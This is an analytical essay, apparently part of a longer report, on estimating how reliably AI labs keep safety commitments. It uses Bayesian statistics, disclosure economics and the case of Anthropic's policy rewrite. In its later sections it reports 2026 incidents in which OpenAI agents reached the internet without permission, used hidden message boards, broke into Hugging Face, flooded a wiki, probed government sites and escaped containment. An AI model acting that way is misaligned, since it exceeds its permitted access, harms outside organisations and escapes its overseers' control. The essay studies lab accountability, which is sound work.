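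Promises follow almost the same pattern. After three kept promises and a uniform prior, the chance that the next four are all kept is 4/8, or one half. Littlewood and Strigini blame the shortage of evidence, not the statistical methods, and doubt that better mathematics will help. Someone who wants to be sure after a thousand hours of testing that a system will run for a million hours without failing has to believe it before the test begins. Similarly, an outsider who is 95% sure after three cases that a lab will keep its promises must have been nearly that sure before them.

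### Cases that share a cause

The beta-binomial model treats the cases as independent tosses of the same coin. But suppose the three failing models were versions of one system, and Calder's managers decided to delay all three at the same meeting. Outsiders have then seen only one decision. With a uniform prior, one success out of one gives an estimate of 0.67, the same as three successes and one breach. The lower bound falls further, from 0.47 for three independent successes to 0.22.

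Most real cases are somewhere in between. The formula for the effective number of cases, which reduced OpenAI's six linked decisions of 2026 to two or three, also applies here. With a correlation of 0.5, Calder's three cases count as 1.5 independent cases, and the estimate is (1.5 + 1) / (1.5 + 2) = 0.71.

That is a good shortcut. Bowyer and colleagues use a fuller statistical model for tests in which several questions concern the same passage of text, so that an AI that misreads the passage gets them all wrong. They give each passage its own success rate, which varies around the overall rate. If we treat Calder's meeting as the passage and set the variation to match a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is 0.72.

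Nobody can measure the correlation from three cases, so the outsider has to judge it from the circumstances. Assuming it is zero is the riskiest choice. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

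Decisions can be linked even when different people make them. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, hoping that the versions will fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini report that this helps much less than it would if the versions failed independently, partly because every team tends to fail on the harder inputs. Similarly, a careful lab and a careless one may both be tempted to break their promises if a trigger arrives when a rival is about to release a better model. If all three of Calder's triggers came in quiet months, its record mostly shows how it behaves when there is little pressure.

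Keeping a commitment once can also make a lab less likely to keep it the next time. A lab that has just shown restraint in public may feel entitled to some leniency, and its past successes would then be a poor reason to expect another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for both kinds of dependence in software, since what a tester can conclude depends on which kind is present.

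### When the lab changes

The coin in the model never changes its weight, so the order of the results doesn't matter. Two kept promises followed by a breach produce the same estimate as a breach followed by two kept promises. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable. For a lab, the order can matter, because a new chief executive may care less about the promise or a rival may catch up.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the same difficulty in software. Repairing a fault may introduce a worse one, so the program's earlier hours without failure count for less after a repair. Running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to regain confidence. An AI lab that reorganises its safety team or rewrites its policy is in the same position, even if it meant the change as an improvement.

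An outsider can allow for gradual change by giving older cases less weight, for example by halving a case's weight for every year that has passed. If Calder kept its promise two years ago, one year ago and today, the cases count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, or 1.75 in all, and the estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.73. Old breaches also lose weight, so if the oldest of the three cases had been a breach, the estimate would be 0.67 with this weighting and 0.60 without it.

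Fading only pulls the estimate back towards the prior. That is reasonable if the lab is as likely to have become more reliable as less. If competition has been getting steadily fiercer, the change has a known direction, so the outsider should also lower the prior. Fading also describes a sudden break poorly. If Calder's founder sold the company last spring, it makes more sense to reduce the weight of everything before the sale, perhaps to a quarter of normal, than to treat the week before the sale as almost the same as the week after.

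An outsider can't estimate the half-life from the data either, so they should choose it before looking at the cases, as with the scoring rules.

### Borrowing from other labs

With so few cases for any one lab, an outsider can also look at other labs. Suppose several labs similar to Calder have faced 20 triggers between them and kept 12 promises, or 60%. Ignoring these cases would waste evidence, but adding them to Calder's own to get 15 out of 23 would be right only if all the labs had exactly the same reliability.

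A hierarchical model is a compromise in which each lab has its own reliability, but these vary around a group average. Bowyer and colleagues use this structure for passages of text, and it works the same way for labs. In a simplified version, the group supplies Calder's prior, which has a mean of 60% and a weight that depends on how similar the labs are.

If labs differ a great deal, the group average might count as only two imaginary cases. Calder's estimate is then (1.2 + 3) / (2 + 3) = 0.84. If labs are very similar, the average might count as 20 cases, and the estimate is (12 + 3) / (20 + 3) = 0.65. Statisticians call this pull towards the group average "shrinkage". A lab with no record would get the group average, 60%.

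With fifty labs, an outsider could estimate the right weight from how much their records varied. If some kept nearly every promise and others almost none, the weight should be small. But only three labs have publicly declared thresholds crossed, and three records are too few to show how alike labs are in general, so an outsider should report the whole range, here from 0.65 to 0.84.

Pooling also requires that the outsider had no reason, before looking at the records, to expect Calder to be better or worse than the other labs. That condition fails if Calder alone has an outside board that can block a release. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish two errors that can arise when judging a new product by similar ones. The old products may be an unrepresentative sample, and the new product may not belong with them. Collecting more cases reduces only the first error. They add that nobody has a convincing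 measure of similarity for software, and the same is true for AI labs.

The promises have to be comparable too. Almost all the thresholds that labs declared in 2025 and 2026 called for safeguards or plans, so pooling those cases would be little help in judging whether a lab would keep a promise to halt development. The labs also watch one another, so similar decisions by two labs may be weaker evidence than two independent decisions.

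### When one case is worth more than a count

Outsiders can sometimes learn more from one decision they understand in detail, including who argued for what and why, than from a tally of ten. Many people who follow the labs closely would object to counting for this reason, and Laplace would have agreed that they are sometimes right.

Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise. Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. Later writers ridiculed him for this, but as Zabell points out, he immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons. The rule applies only to someone who knows nothing beyond how often the event has happened.

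Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, made a related point that Wagenmakers and colleagues quote. Someone who already believes that nature follows uniform laws can learn as much from the first instance of something new as from many. A chemist needs only one or two samples to measure the melting point of a pure compound, because other samples will melt at the same temperature.

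One case can be good evidence of how a lab will decide later if it reveals a mechanism that will still be in place, but this is unusual. Suppose a lab called Calder cannot release a model without an outside trustee's signature. The first time a model fails, the trustee refuses to sign, blocking the release. That refusal is good evidence about later cases, provided that Calder can't replace the trustee. If Calder's chief executive had instead decided to delay after a long argument, outsiders might know every detail of the argument and still have little idea how the next one would end.

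A likelihood ratio can express this kind of knowledge, which a count leaves out. Calder's short delay in the earlier example had a ratio of 1.5, so three independent delays like it have a combined ratio of about 3.4. If the prior probability that the commitment is robust is 25%, the three delays raise it to 53%.

Now suppose Calder has delayed only once, but a lawsuit has made its internal emails public. They show that managers considered several ways to avoid declaring the failure and rejected them because of the promise. Suppose that if a lab has delayed, such emails would turn up with probability 0.5 if its commitment is robust and 0.1 if it is opportunistic. The emails then have a ratio of 5. Multiplying by the delay's ratio of 1.5 gives 7.5, which raises the probability from 25% to 71%, a larger increase than three delays without such emails would produce.

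If Calder had chosen which emails to publish, they would be much weaker evidence. An opportunistic lab might also find some flattering emails, say with probability 0.4. The ratio for the emails would then drop to 1.25, and the probability would reach only 38%. The objection is therefore strongest when the details come from a court, a regulator or a leak, or when they embarrass the people who supply them. Karnofsky's remark that he felt enormous pressure to find Anthropic's models below certain thresholds is an example of an embarrassing detail.

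Understanding why a lab acted matters just as much for breaches. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late. If the cause was confusion over dates, a lab with a robust commitment could easily have done the same, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A written decision to ignore the deadline would be much more likely at an opportunistic lab, but a simple count of failures would treat the two cases the same.

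Likelihood ratios can mislead too, especially when an outsider allows for only two kinds of lab. Suppose a robust lab keeps a demanding promise with probability 0.9 and an opportunistic lab keeps it with probability 0.2. With a starting reliability estimate of 25%, three kept promises raise the estimate to 81%. The Beta(1, 3) prior also starts at 25%, but the same three cases raise it to only 57%. The two-type model gives a higher figure because it excludes labs that keep such promises half the time, so three kept promises make it very likely that the lab is robust. Unless the outsider has a good reason to think that middling labs don't exist, 57% is the safer estimate.

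## Triggers and breaches that outsiders never see

The calculations for Calder assumed that outsiders know of every case, but with real labs they don't. A lab may meet a trigger without declaring it, so nobody outside knows that its promise applied. It may also break a promise without disclosing the breach. But it has every reason to announce a promise it kept, because that makes it look good. The public record will therefore usually make the lab look more reliable than it is.

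### The visible-share formula

Let *h* be the share of triggers on which the lab really does what it promised. Let *a* be the chance that a kept promise becomes publicly known, and *b* the chance that a broken one does. An undeclared trigger normally counts as a broken promise that has not become known. Then:

visible kept share = h·a / (h·a + (1 − h)·b)

Suppose Calder keeps half its promises, and outsiders hear about 90% of those it keeps and 15% of those it breaks. Out of a hundred triggers, Calder keeps its promise 50 times, and outsiders learn of 45. It breaks its promise 50 times, and they learn of 7 or 8. In the cases outsiders hear about, Calder keeps its promise 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.075), or 86%, of the time.

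The formula is easier to run backwards in odds:

true odds = visible odds × b/a

Calder's visible odds are 6 to 1 and *b*/*a* is one sixth, so the true odds are even. The correction depends only on the ratio of *b* to *a*, so a lab that hides nine-tenths of both the good and the bad leaves a small but unbiased record.

If breaches never surface, *b* is zero and the visible share is 100% for any lab that has kept at least one promise. A lab that keeps one promise in ten will have the same perfect record as a lab that keeps nine in ten, so a perfect record is no evidence of how often a lab keeps its promises. The next table shows how this affects the estimate after three kept promises, with the uniform prior and *a* fixed at 0.9.

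| Chance that a breach becomes known (*b*) | Visible share if the lab keeps half its promises | Estimated reliability after three visible kept promises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 0.45 | 67% | 0.74 |
| 0.15 | 86% | 0.66 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 |

In the top row, outsiders hear of good and bad cases equally often, and the estimate is 0.80, the same as Laplace's rule gives. In the bottom row, the estimate stays at its starting value of 0.50.

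Hidden breaches also make each visible breach stronger evidence that a lab is unreliable. If one lab keeps half its promises, another keeps nine in ten, and outsiders see every case, a given case is five times as likely to be a breach at the first lab. If outsiders see 90% of kept promises (*a* = 0.9) but only 15% of breaches (*b* = 0.15), a case they see is about eight times as likely to be a breach at the first lab.

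### Antidepressant trials, where someone could count

Normally nobody can check a calculation like this, because the hidden cases stay hidden, but medicine has an exception. Drug companies seeking US approval must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance, specify then what result will count as success, and later submit the outcomes whether or not a journal publishes them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of twelve antidepressants with what doctors could read in journals.

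| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have found 48 positive results out of 51, or 94%. The true figure was 38 out of 74, or 51%. The published trials also overstated how well the drugs worked by about a third on average.

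If we leave aside the eleven unsuccessful trials that the journals presented as successes, *a* is 37/38, or 0.97, and *b* is 3/36, or 0.08, which gives a visible share of 93%. Running the formula backwards from the published odds of 37 to 3 recovers the FDA's 38 to 36. Including the eleven requires a separate term for failures that become known as successes, and raises the visible share to 94%. A lab's failure also becomes known as a success when the company describes a partly kept promise as fully kept and nobody checks the text.

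Turner and his colleagues could not tell whether the companies had held back the bad results or the journals had rejected them, but the distinction makes no difference to a reader trying to judge a drug. A list of trials drawn up before anyone knew the results made the correction possible. AI labs keep no equivalent public register, which would list every test for a dangerous capability, with its pass mark, before the test begins.

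### Thresholds a lab would rather not cross

An undeclared trigger is the hardest failure to find, since even people inside the lab may disagree about whether it happened. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives the most useful account of how one could come about. Anthropic's old policy had two high thresholds, one for help with weapons and one for automating AI research. People generally understood that once a model crossed either one, the policy required Anthropic to protect it from theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time except pausing development, potentially for years, or something equally drastic. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the thresholds within two years.

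Declaring that a model had crossed one of those lines would therefore have badly hurt Anthropic and, in Karnofsky's opinion, done the public little good. As a result, he says, he felt pressure to conclude that models fell short of the lines and that safeguards were on track, though he saw no unreasonable judgments.

The record could be biased even if both statements are true. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a lab can no longer show that a risk is low but can't show that it is high. More than nine months after Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite efforts that included a large randomised trial. Suppose Calder faces ten equally close calls. Staff under no pressure might declare the trigger met in five of them, and staff under pressure in two. Pressure would then have left three triggers undeclared,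 though nobody could point to a single unreasonable decision.

Outsiders should therefore look at the run of decisions as well as each one. If close calls are like tosses of a fair coin, five in a row will go the lab's way only once in 32 times. The labs' public record doesn't look that one-sided, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both declared thresholds crossed on inconclusive evidence. But the pressure Karnofsky describes came from thresholds that would have forced a pause, and OpenAI's finding about Astra is the only declaration that such a threshold was crossed.

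Karnofsky has an interest in both parts of his account. The pressure is one of his arguments for the rewrite he led, and the absence of unreasonable calls reflects well on him and his colleagues. It would still be odd to dismiss what he says about pressure, because the incentive he describes is plain from the old policy. He expects staff to find it easier to be honest about risk now that a bad finding no longer forces a pause. If he is right, outsiders will hear about more of the dangerous models, but the lab will have promised to do less about them.

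A trigger can also go undeclared because the people who could declare it don't know it has been met. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that there had been forbidden internet access. When the resulting activity knocked out an internal service in early July, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. After they had the service rebuilt, tests resumed, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has since written clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern. Nobody has shown that this episode met a threshold in OpenAI's framework, but evidence that a threshold had been met could fail to reach decision-makers in the same way.

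### What to make of silence

Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, imply that in the right conditions outsiders should assume the worst when a lab publishes nothing about a test.

Suppose every lab has a safety score from 1 to 5, with each score equally common. A lab can publish its score or stay silent, but it can't lie. If all the labs stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 3, so labs with a 4 or a 5 would do better to publish. The silent labs would then have an average of 2, so labs with a 3 would publish as well. That would lower the average to 1.5, so labs with a 2 would publish too. At the end of this process, which economists call unravelling, only labs with a 1 stay silent, and everyone knows that a silent lab has the lowest score.

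The argument requires that outsiders know the lab has a score to publish. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose half the labs have never run the test and can't prove that they haven't. A silent lab may then have nothing to hide. If labs with a 1 or a 2 stay silent along with the untested ones, the average score among silent labs is about 2.6:

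(0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2.57

A lab with a 2 would only hurt itself by publishing, so it stays silent, outsiders can't tell it from an untested lab, and the unravelling stops. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended the model and showed that firms disclose more bad news as outsiders become surer that there is something to disclose. In this example, if only a tenth of labs are untested, labs with a 2 publish and the average among silent labs falls to 1.7.

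Outsiders should therefore be more suspicious of some silences than others. Silence about safety test results is a bad sign when a lab releases a major model, because everyone knows the lab must have run the tests. But outsiders may not know that a model exists if the lab uses it only internally and says nothing about it. Dye's disclosure model fits this second case, which includes most of the triggers that would call for a halt in development.

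A lab can stay silent about an evaluation even when the results are not bad. When Google did not describe its additional evaluations of the upgraded Deep Think, the theory of unravelling would have suggested bad results, yet Google's published evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that no critical level was reached. The theory assumes that publishing has no downside, but labs can have other reasons to keep quiet, such as not wanting to help attackers or competitors.

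The theory also assumes that the audience works all this out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, with a game much like the example above. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess. The first player earned more when the guess was higher. Players usually revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones. Many guessers guessed too high when they heard nothing, so the first player earned more by withholding a low number. The players who withheld had judged their audience fairly accurately.

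The guessers became more sceptical when they learned the true number after every round. People who follow AI labs rarely get this kind of feedback. They may wait months to find out what a lab didn't disclose, if they ever do.

Film studios profit from the same mistake. They sometimes refuse to show critics a film before it opens, and tend to do this with bad films. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) found that films withheld from critics earned 10 to 30% more at the box office than films of similar quality that critics saw in advance. Filmgoers apparently didn't conclude that a film without reviews was probably poor.

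### How long the public waited in 2026

Events at OpenAI in the summer and autumn offer a rare chance to compare when something happened inside a lab with when the public learned of it. Most were not breaches of a safety commitment, but they show how quickly different kinds of news become public.

| Event | When it happened | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff see forbidden internet access and agents' messages | Late May | 26 August | About three months |
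| Long-running model: limited access restored | Several weeks before 20 July | 20 July | Several weeks |
| Visits from OpenAI's network to a wiki its agents had filled with posts | From 21 June | 4 September | 75 days |
| Hugging Face break-in: OpenAI's first alert | 19 July | 21 July | 2 days |
| Stop to much tool use in research clusters | Soon after 19 July | 18 August | About four weeks |
| Two-week training pause begins | About 4 August | 18 August | About two weeks |
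| Finding that Astra might be Critical | Night of 6 August | 7 August | Under a day |
| September escape and pause | 20 September | 25–26 September | At most six days |
| Training resumes | 1 October | 23 October | 22 days |

The last delay in disclosure is the clearest. OpenAI had promised to end its pause only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The public found out on 23 October, when the company published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported. For three weeks, outsiders who believed the pause was still on were wrong. They could not question whether the new safeguards were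 good enough before training restarted.

OpenAI took two weeks to mention its August pause, even though the pause might have earned it some credit, but it admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in the day after making the connection. So it does not simply announce good news early and bad news late. However, Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert, and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep quiet for long.

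The wiki incident is a better test of what OpenAI does when nobody else seems to know. OpenAI's agents wrote thousands of posts on a dormant German site for software developers, and visitors from OpenAI's network appeared there on 21 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged it the next day. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks and kept the incident hidden while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. The June visits alone don't prove that anyone senior knew.

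OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as another instance of misalignment, similar to ones it had already shared, but had handled the Hugging Face break-in through its process for security incidents. The two events do differ, since the break-in compromised another company's security. Still, how a lab classifies an event can decide whether outsiders hear of it in two days or in two months.

More news followed once outsiders knew there was something to find, much as Jung and Kwon's model would predict. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary set of rules, together with six reports on model behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) covered the reports the same day in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents that had occurred on federal government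 websites over the summer. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, separately said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

Outside evaluators also noticed some incidents before OpenAI did. On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute spotted unusual data transfers during its own tests of OpenAI's models and contained the activity within about an hour. The next day Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for OpenAI, told OpenAI that a misconfigured test had let models reach the public internet. OpenAI published a post describing both incidents. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. One incident can affect many organisations, but the number still suggests that the published cases are only part of the total.

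Anyone who had scored OpenAI's summer record on 1 September would have missed the wiki, the six reports and the government websites. A scorer should therefore treat roughly the last six months of any lab's record as incomplete. Even six months may be too short, because a delay can be measured only after it ends. Ranking labs by their number of publicly known incidents would also be a mistake. OpenAI's list is long partly because so many people were looking, and a lab with a shorter list may just have a lower *b*.

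### What the law makes labs report

California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice both require labs to report certain things, mostly to officials.

| Rule | What the lab reports | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| SB 53 | An incident that puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |
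| SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments for a new frontier model | The public | At release |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Within 5 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Within 15 days |

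SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Next Web points out that the wiki doesn't fit the European categories cleanly either.

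California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year. Outsiders may be able to use it to estimate how many incidents the industry has, but they won't learn which lab had them. The European reports don't go to the public. Officials may therefore have a much higher *b* than everyone else.

A lab also largely decides for itself which incidents it has to report. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it analyses each incident to determine whether reporting is required, and then reports to "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines". It doesn't name the authorities or the deadlines in that passage.

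Neither set of rules requires a lab to tell the public when it has broken its own framework, but SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. A lab in California thus has roughly the choice that the economists gave their players, to tell the truth or say nothing. The exception is the public report at release. Documents that the companies published with the models revealed xAI's dishonesty score for Grok Code Fast 1 and OpenAI's missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Promises about training or internal use come with no such documents, so outsiders should assume a lower *b* for them.

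### Putting bounds on *b*

Nobody can observe *b* directly, but an outsider can often narrow it down. The first step is to choose a lab, a type of promise and a period that ended long enough ago for late news to have come out.

Suppose that at the end of 2025 outsiders knew of eleven promises that had come due at Calder that year, nine kept and two broken, so the visible rate was 82%. If *a* is 0.9, Calder actually kept ten. During 2026 a leaked memo reveals a third breach from 2025, and Calder admits to a fourth in a court filing. Outsiders had therefore known of two breaches out of at least four, so *b* was at most 0.5. With ten promises kept and at least four broken, Calder's true rate was at most 10 out of 14, or 71%.

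To find the low end of the range, the outsider needs an upper limit on the number of triggers. If Calder tested twenty models in 2025, and each could have met the trigger only once, it faced at most twenty triggers. It kept ten promises, so it broke at most ten, and outsiders knew of two. So *b* is at least 0.2 and the true rate is at least 50%. The outsider should report a range of 50 to 71% instead of the visible 82%. With numbers this small, the true rate could fall somewhat outside that range by chance.

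An audit gives a more direct estimate. If an auditor with full access to one quarter's records finds five breaches, and the public had known of two, the rule of succession puts *b* at 3/7, or 0.43. The 95% range is wide, from 0.12 to 0.78, but still better than a guess. The lab must not choose the quarter. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would work inside the company. Their task is to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not to check whether OpenAI keeps its promises, though they might come across a breach.

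Whistleblowers matter most when many people know about a breach. If *k* people know and each would speak out with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. With *q* at 2%, that is 33% for twenty people and 4% for two. A decision by two executives not to declare a trigger is far less likely to leak than a release that a whole department knew was premature. Legal protection raises *q*. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks when they report serious dangers or violations to the authorities, and OpenAI (2026) has published a policy on its staff's right to raise concerns. Colleagues who share a loyalty or who each own a lot of the company's stock won't decide independently, so the real chance is probably lower than the formula gives.

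Late admissions are useful too, if outsiders ask what prompted them. Anthropic's unprompted admission about its late tests shows that it will disclose a small lapse, but not that it would disclose a large one. An admission that follows a leak mostly reflects the leak, not the lab's willingness to disclose. The wiki is the only incident in the 2026 record where OpenAI apparently knew of something embarrassing, had time to disclose it and stayed silent until outsiders published. Counting this as one undisclosed case out of one gives an estimate for *b* of 1/3, with a 95% range of 0.01 to 0.84. But the incident wasn't clearly a breach of any commitment, so it barely narrows the range for broken promises.

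An outsider therefore has to try several values for how likely a broken promise at OpenAI is to become known, relative to a kept one. On the strict reading, the company's declared duties scored 4 out of 6, or 67%, which is odds of 2 to 1. If a broken promise is half as likely as a kept one to become known, the true odds are even and the rate is 50%. If it is one sixth as likely, as in Calder's case, the rate is 25%.

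## Commitments changed or withdrawn before they are tested

A lab can keep a clean record, with no breach to hide, by dropping a promise before it is tested. The promises it leaves in place are likely to be the ones it finds easiest to keep.

In 1943 the statistician Abraham Wald dealt with a similar gap in the records of military aircraft. Ground crews could count bullet holes only in the aircraft that came back. If those aircraft had few holes around the engines, the likely reason was that aircraft hit there had crashed, so the engines needed the armour. Adding it where the holes were thickest would have been an example of survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be examined.

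Wald could correct for the missing aircraft because he knew how many had taken off. In one of his examples, 400 aircraft fly a mission and 380 return, 320 with no hits, 32 with one and 28 with more. If enemy fire caused every loss and every hit was equally dangerous, each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing down the aircraft. An outsider judging a lab similarly needs a list of every commitment the lab has made, including those it later deleted. Old versions of the lab's frameworks are the best place to find the deleted ones.

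### Ten promises and one test

Suppose Calder has made ten safety commitments since 2023. It withdrew four before they were tested. Five are still in force, but their triggers have not occurred. The trigger for the last one did occur, and Calder kept that commitment. Its kept rate is therefore 100%, but that rate leaves out the four commitments it withdrew.

Withdrawing a safety commitment before its trigger occurs is like what medical researchers call a competing outcome, because the commitment can then no longer be triggered. In a study of heart attacks, death from cancer is a competing outcome because patients who die of cancer first can never have a heart attack. Researchers treat these patients differently from those who move away, who may still have a heart attack that the study misses.

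Five of Calder's promises have come to one end or the other, four by withdrawal and one by a trigger. If the two continue at the same relative rates, the chance that a promise meets its trigger before Calder withdraws it is:

P(trigger comes first) = trigger rate / (trigger rate + withdrawal rate) = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2

With so few cases, the rule of succession gives a less extreme figure of 2/7, or 0.29, for the chance that a promise lasts until its trigger. Calder kept the one promise that was tested, so the same rule gives a 2/3 chance that it keeps a promise that lasts that long. Multiplying the two gives 0.19, so a new promise from Calder has roughly a one-in-five chance of lasting until its trigger and then being kept.

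Even that may be too high, because the calculation assumes that companies are no more likely to withdraw a commitment when its trigger is near. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that a company that made its commitment only to look good will probably abandon it when it would clearly constrain the company. If the four promises Calder withdrew were the ones that could have forced it to stop training for months, its perfect record comes entirely from promises that were easier to keep.

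A scorer should count withdrawn commitments separately from those kept, broken or still untested, because a withdrawal isn't a breach. The scorer should also keep watching for the event that would have triggered a withdrawn commitment, since it may still occur.

### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

The most important withdrawal so far is Anthropic's. The company described version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic didn't yet have it, the company would pause training of equally capable models. For models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, a threshold called AI R&D-5, it promised at least enough security to stop state-level adversaries from stealing them.

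Anthropic replaced this version with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026. The new version dropped the general commitment to pause. It also made security against states a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer promised a written case that it had controlled the risks from a model able to replace a junior researcher. They also note that it removed hacking from the policy, which had previously listed it as a capability to assess. Six weeks after the change, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of that model's skill at hacking.

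In Version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only in two situations. In one, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

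Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests had too often left risks in Karnofsky's "grey zone", neither clearly low nor clearly high. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to achieve the highest levels of protection. Anthropic had considered defining those levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

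Anthropic's main reason in the policy itself is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was removing a promise because of a conflict it expected. Withdrawals like this keep promises that would be hard to keep out of the record, because they are removed before they are tested.

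In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

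These additions have had some results. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and other unpublished data, and disagreed with the company on an important point. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its own filters. The company had been only moderately confident of meeting that goal.

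But neither addition replaces the old promise. Chris Painter of METR worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Williams and Freund argue that the public would react more strongly to a broken promise to pause than to a report in which Anthropic admitted that a risk was unacceptable and explained why it was going ahead anyway.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

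Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that the policy needed revising. He had thought of the original as a first version. He says its demand for security that could withstand state attackers was so far out of reach that it didn't motivate anyone. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste their time, or make ordinary improvements and hope the threshold was far off. He compares this to running a 5K, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can change its commitments whenever it likes, pointing out that he had been pushing for this change since February 2025.

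Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that the change broke a promise. He says Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance. In one public exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic had evidently not read it. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had only been describing the conditions, not claiming that Anthropic would never change them.

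Habryka finds this unconvincing. He imagines a website that assures a user it is committed to never sharing private messages, then edits its privacy policy a week later and shares them. The site had reserved the right to change its policy, but the user would still feel cheated.

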